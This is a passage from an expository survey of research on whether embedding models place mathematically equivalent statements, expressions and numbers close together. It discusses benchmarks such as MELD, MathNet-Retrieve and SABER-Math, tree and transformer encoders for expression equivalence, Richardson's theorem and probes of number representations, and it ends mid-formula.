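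One pair defines the identity map. In set theory, it is the map $id_A : A \to A$ with $id_A(a) = a$. Category theory describes objects only through the arrows between them, so there it is an arrow $id_A : A \to A$ such that

$$f \circ id_A = f \qquad\text{and}\qquad id_A \circ g = g$$

for every arrow $f$ out of $A$ and every arrow $g$ into $A$. To see that the definitions agree for sets, let $f$ be the function that leaves every element of $A$ where it is. Applying $f$ after $id_A$ changes nothing, so $f \circ id_A$ is $id_A$. The first equation says that it is also $f$, so $id_A$ and $f$ are the same function.

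All the material is part of a basic graduate curriculum. Kvinge (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *Can AI Help Us Find Hidden Connections Across Mathematics?* that most encoders will have seen such material in training, so unfamiliarity is an unlikely reason for failure.

### What the encoders place nearest

Ye and colleagues embedded all 540 statements with six existing encoders. The table also includes two encoders that they trained themselves, called MathLeap. Recall@k is the percentage of statements whose partner is among the k nearest neighbours.

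| Encoder | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@20 | Mean rank of partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B | 2.8 | 11.1 | 31.7 | 94.7 |
| KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B | 10.4 | 35.2 | 64.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 13.7 | 45.0 | 70.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 17.0 | 47.8 | 78.1 | 16.1 |
| Harrier-OSS-27B | 19.4 | 48.3 | 78.5 | 15.2 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 25.0 | 62.8 | 88.9 | 10.3 |
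| MathLeap-Qwen-8B | 27.2 | 63.1 | 89.8 | 9.7 |
| MathLeap-Octen-8B | 28.9 | 63.7 | 89.8 | 9.3 |

Even Octen, the best existing encoder, ranks another statement above the equivalent one three times out of four. Ye and colleagues conclude that the encoders group statements mostly by subfield. They illustrate this with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional vectors on a plane. In their plot of the 30 pairs about vector spaces and modules, the vector-space statements cluster together and so do the module statements.

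The grouping is far from complete, though. Each statement has 29 companions from the same subfield in its set of 30 pairs. If an encoder always placed all 29 nearer than the partner, the partner would never rank above 30th and Recall@20 would be zero. Qwen3-Embedding-8B's Recall@20 is 78.1%, so in most cases the partner ranks above at least ten of the companions, despite the difference in vocabulary. A random ranking would put the partner first about 0.2% of the time, so even the weakest encoder does much better than chance.

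Some of this success may come from shared wording or notation rather than the mathematics. For example, the two definitions of the identity map both contain the string $id_A : A \to A$, so an encoder could match them by that string alone. A baseline that counts shared words and symbols would show how often this overlap is enough to find the partner.

### Training on formal and informal versions

To improve the encoders, Ye and colleagues needed many more equivalent pairs than MELD contains. They took them from mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean. For each theorem they had two Lean versions and an English summary, and for about 85% of the theorems they added a rephrased summary from a small language model. The training set covered 118,334 theorems and definitions. They trained the encoders for about eight hours on a single chip, using a contrastive loss that treated the versions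 of each theorem or definition as matching texts.

This training raised Qwen3-Embedding-8B's Recall@1 on MELD from 17.0% to 27.2%. The gain is notable because the training mostly matched English with Lean, while MELD contains no Lean and requires matching English statements from different subfields. Kvinge conjectures that learning to match formal and informal versions makes the encoder rely more on mathematical meaning.

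This calls for some caution. According to the model card *MathLeap-Octen-8B*, Octen is a version of Qwen3-Embedding-8B with further training for retrieval, and it already scores 25.0% on MELD. Further retrieval training without the MathLeap pairs is therefore associated with a gain of 8 points. Applying the MathLeap recipe to Octen added only 3.9 points at Recall@1 and nothing at Recall@10 (77.4% before and 77.2% after). The card's figures also come from a single training run, so how much they would vary between runs is unknown.

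After the training, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Octen both did worse on two other tasks. These were scored by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results are nearer the top of the first ten. Qwen3-Embedding-8B's score fell from 0.859 to 0.821 on finding duplicate questions on MathOverflow, a website for research mathematicians, and from 0.136 to 0.103 on finding the library theorems needed for the next step of a Lean proof. Ye and colleagues suspect over-specialisation, and they point out that the training data contained no half-finished proofs.

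The decline on duplicate questions is some evidence against the view that the encoder now represents meaning better, since duplicates also express the same mathematics in different words. But they are less rigorous than theorem statements, and matching them may depend more on the general ability to process English that the encoder lost.

Ye and colleagues also generated false statements nearly identical to true ones, for example by dropping a needed assumption or reversing a product where the order matters. Training the encoder to push these away from the originals worsened its performance, so they left the false statements out. The final models learned to bring different versions of a theorem together, but they were not specifically trained to separate a theorem from a slightly altered, false copy.

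### Competition problems and their near misses

MathNet-Retrieve, a benchmark of olympiad problems, contains near misses of this kind. Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026), in *MATHNET*, had the language model Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each problem at three levels of difficulty and write similar problems that are not equivalent. They kept only the pairs on which Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 agreed.

One original problem is to find all positive integers n such that, for every divisor d of n, either d + 1 divides n or d + 1 is prime. The easy version mainly renames the letters. The medium version replaces "is prime" with "has exactly two divisors". In the hard version, a theatre manager arranges n seats into rows. The near miss keeps the original wording but is about every d² that divides n + 1.

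The encoders then searched 117,088 problems for the equivalents of about 15,000 originals. The two strongest encoders were Qwen3-Embedding-4B, with an average Recall@1 of 5.9% over the three levels, and Google's gemini-embedding-001, with 4.6%.

These averages make the encoders look worse than they are. All three levels use the same queries and the same collection, but at each level only that level's version counts as correct. If the easy version comes first, the encoder fails the medium and hard tests, even though it has found an equivalent problem. Only one problem can come first for each query, so a perfect encoder could average at most 33.3%. Adding up the three levels for Qwen3-Embedding-4B gives the share of queries for which any equivalent version came first:

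$$14.76 + 2.91 + 0.01 = 17.68\%$$

Recall also rises quickly when more of the top results are counted. On the easy level, Qwen3-Embedding-4B had a Recall@1 of 14.8% but a Recall@5 of 83.5%. This jump suggests that a few particular documents, such as the near misses, often rank just above the right answer. On the hard level, the correct version was almost never first, though gemini-embedding-001 ranked it in the top ten 53.7% of the time.

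Wen and colleagues attribute the failures to encoders matching superficial keywords such as "triangle" or "polynomial". The steep drop in scores from the easy level to the hard one fits this explanation, because the harder versions share less wording with the original. But they also change the notation and the setting, so the scores don't show that keyword matching is the cause.

*SABER-MATH* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, compared how well the formulas alone and the words alone matched a query to its most relevant documents. Weaker systems tended to rely more on formulas, without necessarily capturing their meaning. The best encoders, trained on material that requires reasoning, also relied on formulas more than general-purpose encoders did. An encoder can therefore match symbols superficially, as it can keywords, and how much it relies on formulas is weak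 evidence of whether it interprets them correctly.

The main SABER-Math test measures how related two problems are, not whether they are equivalent. A language model compared candidates two at a time for relevance to a query, and Georgiev and colleagues converted the results into a graded score. General-purpose encoders did worse on algebra than on geometry. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, for example, had an nDCG@10 of 0.569 on algebra and 0.647 on geometry.

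A second experiment is closer to a test of equivalence. Georgiev and colleagues had a language model rephrase 1,000 problems, changing the variable names, the story and, where possible, the notation. Each encoder then had to match the two versions of a problem in a pool of about 71,000 documents. Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranked the right match first 17.5% of the time. ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B, one of the encoders trained on reasoning data, ranked it first 45.4% of the time and in the top four 71.3% of the time. BM25, a standard method based on shared words, ranked it first 8.4% of the time. Training evidently makes a large difference, although ReasonEmbed is also the bigger model.

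### Good probes and bad retrieval

An encoder can fail such tests even if a probe could read the mathematical content of its vectors perfectly. Consider three invented embeddings with three coordinates each:

$$A = (1, 0, 0.2) \qquad B = (0, 1, 0.2) \qquad C = (1, 0, -0.2)$$

The first two coordinates record which subfield's vocabulary a statement uses, and the third records what it states. A and B are the same theorem in different vocabularies. C uses the same vocabulary as A but states something else. All three vectors have length $\sqrt{1.04}$, so

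$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{1.04} \approx 0.04 \qquad \cos(A,C) = \frac{1 - 0.2 \times 0.2}{1.04} \approx 0.92$$

A search for A's nearest neighbour therefore returns C. But a linear probe with weights (0, 0, 1) and no bias gives A and B a score of 0.2 and C a score of −0.2, so it classifies all three correctly by content. In cosine similarity, differences in vocabulary outweigh differences in content, as other variation outweighed sentiment in the film reviews.

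The example also helps show when a ranking by cosine similarity uses the content of the vectors. If we set the third coordinate of every vector to zero, C is still nearer to A than B is, so this search did not use the content, even though it could be decoded.

The third coordinate can decide the result of a different search. Let D = (0, 1, −0.2) be the vector for theorem C restated in B's vocabulary. If we search for A only among statements in that vocabulary, B correctly ranks first, with a similarity of 0.04 against −0.04 for D. Without the third coordinate, which carries the content, the two would tie at zero. Whether an encoder uses a piece of information therefore depends on the search as well as on the vectors.

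This matters for MELD because Kvinge's proposed application is to look for results in one field that lie unusually close to results in another. A mathematician doing this could exclude her own field from the search, which would remove the statements that share her vocabulary. MELD's Recall@1 includes those statements, so it may understate how useful an encoder would be for this purpose. Searching only the 30 statements on the partner's side could not worsen the partner's rank and might improve it, though chance Recall@1 would also rise to 3.3%.

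Scaling up the third coordinate would also fix the original search, without adding any information to the vectors. If we multiply it by 5, the vectors become (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1). The similarity of A and B then rises to 0.5, and that of A and C drops to 0.

MathLeap's training might have done something similar, by amplifying directions that already encoded the content. To test this, a researcher could freeze Qwen3-Embedding-8B and train only a linear map on its output, using the same Lean and English pairs. If the map alone raised Recall@1 to near 27.2%, most of the relevant information was probably already in the original vectors. If it helped little, MathLeap's training more likely changed what the inner layers compute. The example with three invented vectors shows that a probe can succeed on vectors that work badly for retrieval, but it doesn't show that real encoders have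 such a coordinate.

### Language models wrote the pairs

An obvious objection to both benchmarks is that language models wrote the pairs and may have made mistakes. Mathematical errors of this kind are easy to miss. To illustrate strict equivalence, for instance, Wen and colleagues list these two equations:

$$4^x + 6^x = 9^x \qquad\qquad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^x + \left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^x = \tfrac{5}{2}$$

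The first has one solution, about 1.19, and the second has two, about 1.71 and −1.71, so they are not equivalent. (They appear in the paper's explanation of its categories, not necessarily in the benchmark.)

Even if a tenth of MELD's pairs were wrong, those errors would explain at most 10 of the 75 points that Octen loses at Recall@1. The editing is a bigger concern, because Ye and colleagues revised the pairs to make them less similar. The scores are therefore for deliberately difficult cases and may not predict how often an encoder would miss the equivalent theorems that mathematicians normally encounter.

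Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the equivalent statements and GPT-5.5 checked them, so the poor retrieval is a failure of the embeddings, not of language models in general. Kvinge studies encoders anyway because very few mathematicians could afford to run a leading language model over every mathematics paper on a preprint server.

But language models also have trouble when given only one of the two statements. In *TREAT*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) disguised known theorems by rewriting their formulas, for instance by replacing a ≤ b with "there is an s ≥ 0 such that b = a + s". They asked six language models to name each theorem, including only theorems that all six claimed to know. GPT-5.4 Pro did best, with 60.73% correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 52.5%, although it had judged the disguised versions equivalent to the originals when given both.

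An encoder has a harder task than a model that processes both statements together, because it must encode each one without access to the other. In SABER-Math, Qwen3-Reranker-4B, which processes the query and the document together, scored 0.683, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 0.615. Some of the encoders' weakness may therefore come from compressing each text into a vector separately.

A search engine can avoid part of the problem by having a language model write a short description of each theorem in plain English. Alexander and colleagues did this for 9.2 million theorems and embedded the descriptions. In a test with 111 queries from mathematicians, a small encoder found the right theorem among its first 20 results 25.2% of the time, compared with 9.0% when it embedded the original LaTeX. The gain came from changing the encoder's input, so it is not evidence that the encoder recognises equivalent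 formulas.

### Degrees of equivalence

Equivalence is also less clear-cut for theorems than for expressions. In strict logic, any two theorems that follow from the same axioms are equivalent, because both are true whenever the axioms are. By that standard, Pythagoras's theorem is equivalent to the infinitude of the primes. MELD needs a narrower notion, in which two theorems are equivalent if a standard translation turns one into the other, but it is not always clear which translations should count.

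Even the identity map is a borderline case. The two definitions agree for sets, but the one from category theory is more general because it also covers groups, spaces and much else. Mazdarani and Toxtli's checking procedure labelled "stronger" and "weaker" versions separately, and they excluded both. Wen and colleagues distinguish problems that are strictly equivalent, problems that share a method and problems that share only a topic. If a test accepts only one right answer, it treats a near neighbour that generalises the query as no better than an unrelated statement. This could explain some of the errors at Recall@1, but it does not explain why statements cluster by vocabulary.

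One could also defend the encoders on the grounds that nobody trained them for this task. Their developers mostly trained them for search, and someone searching for a theorem about vector spaces will usually find other theorems about vector spaces useful. Clustering theorems by subfield therefore counts as success at search.

This is a plausible explanation of the low scores, but it doesn't support the claim that these encoders' distances follow mathematical equivalence. It does imply that the scores are weak evidence of what an encoder could learn with different training. The MathLeap experiment is only a first indication, because its pairs came from Lean and it made performance worse on some tasks. Experiments with encoders trained on symbolic equivalence from the start give a clearer answer, since the rules of algebra determine which expressions are equivalent.

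## Encoders trained to place equal expressions together

If an encoder trained only on equivalence still places equal expressions far apart, the cause cannot be a mismatch between its training and the test. If it places them close together, that result shows that a network can learn to do this from such training, but not that general-purpose encoders have learned it from ordinary text.

### Following the syntax tree

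Allamanis, Chanthirasegaran and colleagues (2017) introduced the neural equivalence network, or EqNet, in *Learning Continuous Semantic Representations of Symbolic Expressions*. An EqNet follows an expression's syntax tree, which specifies which operation applies to what, instead of processing the expression as a string of tokens. For (c + a) − a, it starts with learned vectors for c and a, combines them into a vector for c + a, and then combines that with the vector for a. The whole expression equals c, so the result should be close to the vector for c.

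To combine two vectors $r_1$ and $r_2$, the network computes

$$h = \sigma(W_1[r_1, r_2]), \qquad v = W_2[r_1, r_2] + W_3h, \qquad r = \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $[r_1, r_2]$ is the two vectors joined end to end and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Each operation has its own learned weights $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$. The last step gives every vector length 1, and without it the networks with more than one layer performed badly.

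The network is trained to predict which equivalence class an expression belongs to. An extra term in the loss penalises errors in reconstructing the vectors for an operation's inputs and output after they are compressed to eight coordinates. Allamanis and colleagues hoped that this compression would remove details of notation and keep the meaning.

Their datasets contain every expression up to a certain size. SimpPoly8, for example, has all 3,477 expressions that combine a, b and c using up to three additions or subtractions, grouped into 104 classes of equivalent expressions. Poly8 also allows multiplication, and Bool8 consists of logical formulas in three variables. The researchers kept 20% of the classes entirely out of training, so this is a structural split. The score is the share of a test expression's five nearest neighbours that are equivalent to it, adjusted for classes with fewer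 than five members.

On the held-out classes, EqNet scored 98.9% on SimpPoly8, 86.2% on Poly8 and 58.1% on Bool8. A surface baseline that mainly counts symbols scored 36.1%, 13.9% and 10.7%.

SimpPoly8 is easier than its name suggests because it has no multiplication. An expression's class depends only on the net number of times each variable is added or subtracted, so three numbers are enough to identify it. Both a − (b − c) and (a + c) − b become (1, −1, 1). A network could classify every expression correctly by learning to add these lists for + and subtract them for −. This would be real algebra, since the list is a canonical form, but of a very simple kind. Multiplication was harder. In Poly8, which includes it, the nearest neighbour of b·b − b was b·b·b − b, which is not equivalent.

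### Writing an equivalent expression

An EqNet needs the syntax tree as input, so another program has to interpret the brackets first. Gangwar and Kani (2022), in *Semantic Representations of Mathematical Expressions in a Continuous Vector Space*, trained an ordinary transformer, SemEmb, which takes a sequence of symbols. Its encoder turns the symbols into vectors, and its decoder learns to use those vectors to write an equivalent expression, such as tan(x) for sin(x)/cos(x). After training, the researchers discard the decoder and pool the encoder's vectors into one by taking the largest value in each coordinate.

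The loss never compares two embeddings, so any closeness between equivalent expressions is a by-product of training. It probably arises because the same outputs are correct for both expressions, and the decoder can produce them more easily from similar vectors.

As a control, Gangwar and Kani trained StructEmb, a model with the same architecture, to copy its input. They then trained both kinds of model on the datasets from Allamanis and colleagues. The table gives the percentage scores on held-out classes. BoolL5 has ten variables and 7,312 classes, but only short formulas.

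| Dataset | Symbol counts | EqNet | StructEmb | SemEmb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpPoly8 | 36.1 | 98.9 | 47.6 | 98.9 |
| Poly8 | 13.9 | 86.2 | 32.7 | 87.3 |
| Bool8 | 10.7 | 58.1 | 30.6 | 100.0 |
| BoolL5 | 31.1 | 75.2 | 38.3 | 36.0 |

The first three rows are good evidence that the training target matters, since SemEmb and StructEmb differ in little else, though SemEmb did have many more training examples because one class of expressions yields many pairs. But on BoolL5, SemEmb did no better than the model that copies its input. It scored 68.7% there on new formulas from classes in its training data, so a good deal of what it had learned applied only to those classes.

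### One more operation

Both groups also tested their networks on larger expressions than those in the training data. Allamanis and colleagues report that EqNet did only slightly worse on such tests, averaged over 11 pairs of datasets. SemEmb's scores fell much further:

| Expressions | Operations in training | Operations in testing | SemEmb | SemEmb trained on the larger set | StructEmb trained on the larger set |
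|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c with + and − | up to 3 | up to 4 | 65.9 | 99.8 | 40.1 |
| One variable with +, − and × | up to 4 | up to 6 | 29.8 | 99.6 | 38.7 |
| Logic, three variables | up to 4 | up to 7 | 32.5 | 100.0 | 30.6 |

The first row is more informative than the last two, where SemEmb's training sets were small and it had already done poorly on new classes of the original size (74.1% and 57.7%). SemEmb scored 98.9% on expressions with up to three additions or subtractions, but only 65.9% when a fourth was allowed. If it had learned a general procedure for counting how often each variable is added or subtracted, one more operation should have made little difference.

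The architecture probably explains part of the contrast with EqNet. An EqNet applies the same step at every node of the tree, so a larger expression only requires more repetitions. SemEmb also has to work out from a longer sequence which operation applies to what, and this may cause its errors. A text encoder has to both work out the structure and represent the expression, so it makes little practical difference which task causes the errors.

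### Generating equivalent forms with an e-graph

The number of training examples also matters. For SemEmb's main dataset, Gangwar and Kani used SymPy, a computer algebra program that tends to simplify an expression directly and so produces few versions of it. *E-Gen* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2025) generated many more versions with an e-graph, a data structure that stores equivalent expressions compactly by sharing their parts.

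An e-graph sorts expressions into classes, and all the members of a class are equal. For (x + 8) − 8, it starts with four classes, one each for x, 8, x + 8 and the whole expression. A program then applies rewrite rules:

1. The rule (x + y) − z → x + (y − z) adds x + (8 − 8) to the class of the whole expression, and creates a new class for 8 − 8.
2. The rule x − x → 0 adds 0 to the class of 8 − 8.
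3. The rule x + 0 → x shows that the whole expression equals x, so the program merges their two classes.

The program can now write out equivalent forms by choosing any member of a class wherever that class appears. The merged class contains both x and (x + 8) − 8, so the program can replace the x inside x + 8 with (x + 8) − 8 and repeat this forever. Zheng and colleagues therefore limited each form to 25 tokens.

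They started from about 5,000 expressions and applied around 800 rules, which produced an average of 102 forms per expression. One cluster of equivalent forms contains tanh(3x + 4) − 6, 1/coth(3x + 4) − 6 and sinh(3x + 4) sech(3x + 4) − 6. They trained one encoder to write equivalent expressions, as SemEmb does, and two with a contrastive loss. Each contrastive example consisted of an expression, an equivalent one, and a random one from another cluster.

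The table compares the first encoder and the better of the contrastive ones with SemEmb, in per cent.

| Test | Trained to write equivalents | Contrastive | SemEmb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 8,077 expressions into 279 clusters | 96.7 | 97.6 | 37.7 |
| Choosing the equivalent among seven candidates | 76.4 | 50.4 | 28.6 |
| Finding mistakes in derivations (F1) | 78.0 | 77.6 | 53.6 |
| Analogies | 70.4 | 64.7 | 54.9 |

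The contrastive encoder looks very different in the first two rows. In the second test, the right answer looks unlike the query, three wrong candidates are small edits of the query, and three are small edits of the right answer. For example, if the query is the derivative of 2x + sin(x − 4)/6, the encoder has to rank 2 + cos(x − 4)/6 above both 2 + cos(x/4)/6 and the derivative of 3x + sin(x − 4)/6. Guessing would succeed 14% of the time.

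The score is probably low because randomly chosen expressions rarely differ from the original by a single digit, so contrastive training did little to train the encoder to separate such pairs. An encoder trained to write equivalent expressions has to preserve these differences, because one wrong digit makes the output incorrect. The 97.6% for clustering is therefore weak evidence for the geometry claim, and the 76.4%, though lower, is stronger evidence.

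For the third test, Zheng and colleagues used SymPy to generate step-by-step derivations and inserted mistakes. The encoder flags a step if its cosine similarity to the previous step falls below a threshold. Of the 18,462 steps, 2,974 contained mistakes. The encoder trained to write equivalents flagged 81.6% of these, and 74.7% of its flags were correct. This gives an F1 of about 78%, compared with about 28% for flagging every step. This is the best evidence of transfer in the study, since a different program wrote the steps. But the derivations start from expressions in the same corpus, so the test shows transfer to new sequences of rewrites more than to new kinds of expression.

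### Adding and subtracting embeddings

The analogy test borrows an idea from word embeddings, where the vector for "Berlin" minus "Germany" plus "France" should come out near "Paris". To complete "$x_1$ is to $y_1$ as $x_2$ is to what?", the researchers compute

$$z = f(y_1) - f(x_1) + f(x_2)$$

where $f$ is the encoder, and find the expression whose embedding is closest to $z$.

The encoder trained to write equivalents correctly completed the analogy "x is to ln x as coth x is to what?" with ln(coth x). For "x is to ln x as cos⁻¹ x is to what?", it gave cos⁻¹(ln x) instead of ln(cos⁻¹ x), applying the two functions in the wrong order.

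No encoder could reliably avoid this error. In the second analogy, $z$ is f(ln x) − f(x) + f(cos⁻¹ x). Swapping the two functions gives a new analogy: x is to cos⁻¹ x as ln x is to what? The correct answer changes to cos⁻¹(ln x), because the order in which functions are applied usually matters, but $z$ stays the same because it is a sum of the same terms. If both correct answers are among the candidates, at most one of the two analogies can be solved correctly.

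Gangwar and Kani's analogies include such a pair, with sin and log. SemEmb gave sin(log x) both times and StructEmb gave log(sin x) both times, so each got one right. The encoder's success with coth therefore doesn't show that it represents the order in which functions apply.

Other analogies can be solved just by recognising equal expressions. One states that tan x is to tan(x + π) as csc x is to csc(x + 2π). Since tan x and tan(x + π) are equal, the encoder may give them nearly the same vector. If it does, they cancel, and $z$ is approximately f(csc x). Zheng and colleagues had removed the other expressions equal to csc x from the candidates, so the nearest one should be csc(x + 2π). The encoder's correct answer is good evidence that it recognises equal expressions, which the clustering test had already measured, but it doesn't show that the encoder knows how often each function repeats.

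### Separate vectors for premises and conclusions

Logic offers another test of whether one vector can hold enough content for a later calculation. *Can Language Models Learn Embeddings of Propositional Logic Assertions?* (Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues, 2024) embedded each premise of an argument separately, combined the vectors, and compared the result with the vector for the conclusion.

In theory this can work perfectly. Give each statement a vector with one coordinate for every combination of truth values, and set a coordinate to 1 if the statement is true in that case and 0 otherwise. For two basic statements, a and b, the cases are "both true", "only a", "only b" and "neither":

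$$a = (1,1,0,0) \qquad a \to b = (1,0,1,1) \qquad b = (1,0,1,0)$$

Taking the smaller value in each coordinate combines the premises. For a and a → b, this gives (1, 0, 0, 0), where the 1 marks the only case in which both are true. The premises entail the conclusion if no coordinate of the combined vector is larger than the matching coordinate of the conclusion's vector. This holds for b, so a and a → b together entail b, an inference called modus ponens.

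The drawback is that $n$ basic statements require $2^n$ coordinates. Ariyani and colleagues cite a proof that no shorter vector is always exact if a standard pooling operation has to combine the premises. A vector of 1,000 coordinates can therefore handle at most nine basic statements.

BERT was trained to turn English sentences such as "Alice is great" into vectors that work roughly like this. On new problems of the same kind, the vectors gave the right answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a model that processed premises and conclusion together. On one set of problems generated differently, the two were about equal (89.0% and 88.8%).

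These averages hide some basic failures. The encoder recognised only 21.0% of modus ponens arguments and 1.2% of arguments whose conclusion was a tautology, a statement that is always true. A badly set threshold explains part of this. Each extra premise can only lower the combined vector, and the training problems had up to ten premises, so the threshold was too strict for arguments with two. After the researchers relaxed it, the encoder recognised 62.2% of the modus ponens arguments but still only 4.7% of the tautology arguments. The model that processed everything together recognised every modus ponens argument but only 0.9% of the tautology arguments, so separate embedding is not the only cause of the failures.

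In another variant, BERT encoded all the premises together as one vector. This gave the network more context, but accuracy fell to 69.2%. As with EqNet's syntax tree, the design that did better already contained some of the logic, in this case the rule for combining premises.

### What a learned list of rewrites could explain

An encoder could do very well on E-Gen's clustering test by learning a few hundred rewrites, such as 1/coth(u) = tanh(u), and giving similar vectors to expressions that they connect. Zheng and colleagues created their starting expressions by filling templates with every available operator and number, so a test cluster may differ from a training cluster only in a number, in which case the same rewrites would work for both.

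Knowing rewrite rules can be part of doing algebra. Computer algebra programs rely heavily on them, and so does a student who multiplies out 2(x+3). The important difference is between storing rewrites for familiar expressions and applying several in a row to any expression, and tests on larger expressions can separate the two. EqNet's results suggest a procedure that keeps working as expressions grow, whereas SemEmb's fit something closer to storage, at least with the amount of training data it had.

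An encoder could also apply its rewrites perfectly and still fail on identities outside the list. To test this, a researcher could remove a rule before generating the training data and check whether the encoder still places the rule's two sides together. She would also have to remove enough other rules that the identity can't be derived from those that remain. For example, tanh u = sinh u · sech u follows from tanh u = sinh u / cosh u and sech u = 1/cosh u. This is easy to check with the e-graph. If the remaining rules still put both sides in the same class, the identity isn't new.

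Success on an identity not covered by the training rewrites would suggest that the vectors reflect the functions' values and not only those rewrites. Zheng and colleagues held out clusters of expressions but not rewrite rules. Their comparison with SemEmb comes closest to such a test because SemEmb had trained on SymPy's rewrites. It sorted only 37.7% of the e-graph's expressions correctly, but some of those expressions contain functions it had never encountered, such as sech.

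### Why no encoder can always be right

A program can always check whether two polynomials are equivalent by multiplying them out. For logical formulas it can compare truth tables, though these double in size with every variable. When expressions can include functions such as sine, no algorithm works in every case. Richardson's theorem (1968) covers expressions built from x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 by addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine, the exponential function and absolute value. It states that no algorithm can determine, for every such expression, whether it equals 0 for all values of x. This is a test of whether the expression is equivalent to 0, so no algorithm can decide equivalence for all pairs of these expressions either.

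The last step of the proof uses the fact that, for any expression G, |G| − G is 0 for all x exactly when G is never negative. Richardson showed how to construct G from an equation in whole numbers so that G is negative somewhere exactly when the equation has a solution. An algorithm that decides whether any two expressions are equivalent would therefore also determine which of these equations have solutions, which no algorithm can do for all of them.

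An encoder followed by a threshold on cosine similarity is an algorithm, so it must get some of these expressions wrong, however long its vectors are. E-Gen's operators include all the ones in the theorem. We therefore shouldn't expect perfect accuracy from an encoder or a computer algebra program. SymPy sometimes took too long to check one of SemEmb's outputs, and Gangwar and Kani counted those outputs as errors.

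But the theorem doesn't explain most of the mistakes in these studies. It concerns an infinite collection of expressions, and for any finite list a table of the right answers exists, even if nobody knows how to compute it. It also doesn't apply to polynomials. When SemEmb's score fell from 98.9% to 65.9%, the expressions only added and subtracted three variables, so counting how many times each variable was added and subtracted would have settled every case.

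## Numbers and correct sums in text embeddings

An encoder can place 2(x+3) closer to 2x+6 than to 2x+8 only if its vectors reflect the difference between 6 and 8. General-purpose encoders are bad at such distinctions. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of them on sentences in which only a number determines the right answer, and found that they did little better than chance.

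### Larger and smaller numbers

The test has 1,000 finance questions, each with two possible answers. One question asks which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200. The right answer gives a stock's ratio as 220, and the wrong answer is the same sentence with 180. Deng and colleagues took the questions from an existing financial dataset. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 then reversed the comparison in each one, so that half the questions ask for values below a threshold, and wrote the answers. An encoder gets a question right if the question's embedding has a higher cosine similarity to the right answer's embedding than to the wrong answer's.

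Deng and colleagues ran the test with 18 number formats, including percentages, decimals and four-digit integers. The average accuracy was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56%, and older designs averaged 51%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B had the highest average, 58.5%, followed by NV-Embed-v2 with 57.8%. NV-Embed-v2 also had the highest score on any one format, 74.2% on numbers such as 0.8. On four-digit integers, the average encoder did no better than guessing.

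An encoder could score 100% on this task while ignoring the threshold. When a question asks for a value above the threshold, the right answer always contains the larger of the two numbers, so the encoder would only need to place large numbers near questions with "above" and small numbers near questions with "below". Even the best encoders scored far below 100%, which is strong evidence against the geometry claim for numbers in sentences of this kind.

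The encoders did much better on "above" questions than on "below" questions. An encoder that always favoured the larger number would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong, so some of the correct answers may come from such a preference rather than from any comparison.

Several explanations don't fully account for the low scores. Encoders often split long numbers into several tokens, and accuracy fell as numbers gained significant digits. But writing 24 as "twenty-four", which avoids unusual tokens, helped only slightly. Numbers that were probably common in the training data had no clear advantage over rarer ones. Fin-E5, an encoder with extra training on financial text, did no better overall than the encoder it was based on.

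The text around a number seems to be part of the reason embedding models represent numbers poorly. Deng and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to embed one sentence about a shareholder 1,000 times, changing only the size of the shareholding from 1 to 1,000. The vectors for consecutive numbers were almost identical, and more alike than the vectors for the numbers alone. Most encoders also did better when the question was only which number is above 200.

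Deng and colleagues then trained a linear regression to predict the number from an answer's embedding. They concluded that numbers are easier to read from the older encoders than from those built on large language models, but their scores do not support this. They used adjusted R²,

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of test examples and $p$ is the number of coordinates. The adjustment should penalise a regression for using many coordinates. But when $p$ is at least as large as $n$, the denominator is negative, so a worse fit gets a higher score. All 13 scores were above 1, which is possible only in this situation.

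If the test set had 300 answers (30% of 1,000), we can calculate the ordinary R² from the adjusted score. The highest adjusted score, 4.98 for the encoder MiniLM-L6, corresponds to an R² of about −0.13, which is worse than always predicting the average. Qwen3-Embedding-8B's score of 1.02 corresponds to about 0.75. By this calculation, the encoders built from large language models range from about 0.67 to 0.87. If so, a linear probe could estimate the rough size of a number from vectors whose cosine similarities barely reflect it.

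### A probe with waves in it

A probe can predict a number's rough size accurately and still rarely get its exact value. If a probe predicts whole numbers from 0 to 999 with an R² of 0.99, its typical error is still about 29. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, rounding the prediction gives the right number only about 1.4% of the time.

In earlier probing studies of language models, linear probes for a number or its logarithm similarly gave estimates that correlated with the true value but were rarely exact. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* that these errors came mostly from the probes, although researchers had concluded that the models represent numbers imprecisely.

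Kadlčík and colleagues studied three families of language models, Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2, which have a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999. Their probes read each token's starting vector, before any layer has processed it. A model has only one such vector for 42, so a probe cannot learn to recognise 42 from several examples. They divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested the probe on each group after training it on the others. The probe therefore had to identify numbers whose vectors were not in its training data.

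They compared four forms of probe. The first two are a linear probe, $a \cdot x + b$, and its logarithmic counterpart, $e^{a \cdot x + b} - 1$, each rounded to the nearest whole number. The other two give every candidate number $i$ a score and choose the highest:

$$\text{score}_i(x) = (W_{\text{out}}\,s_i)\cdot(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

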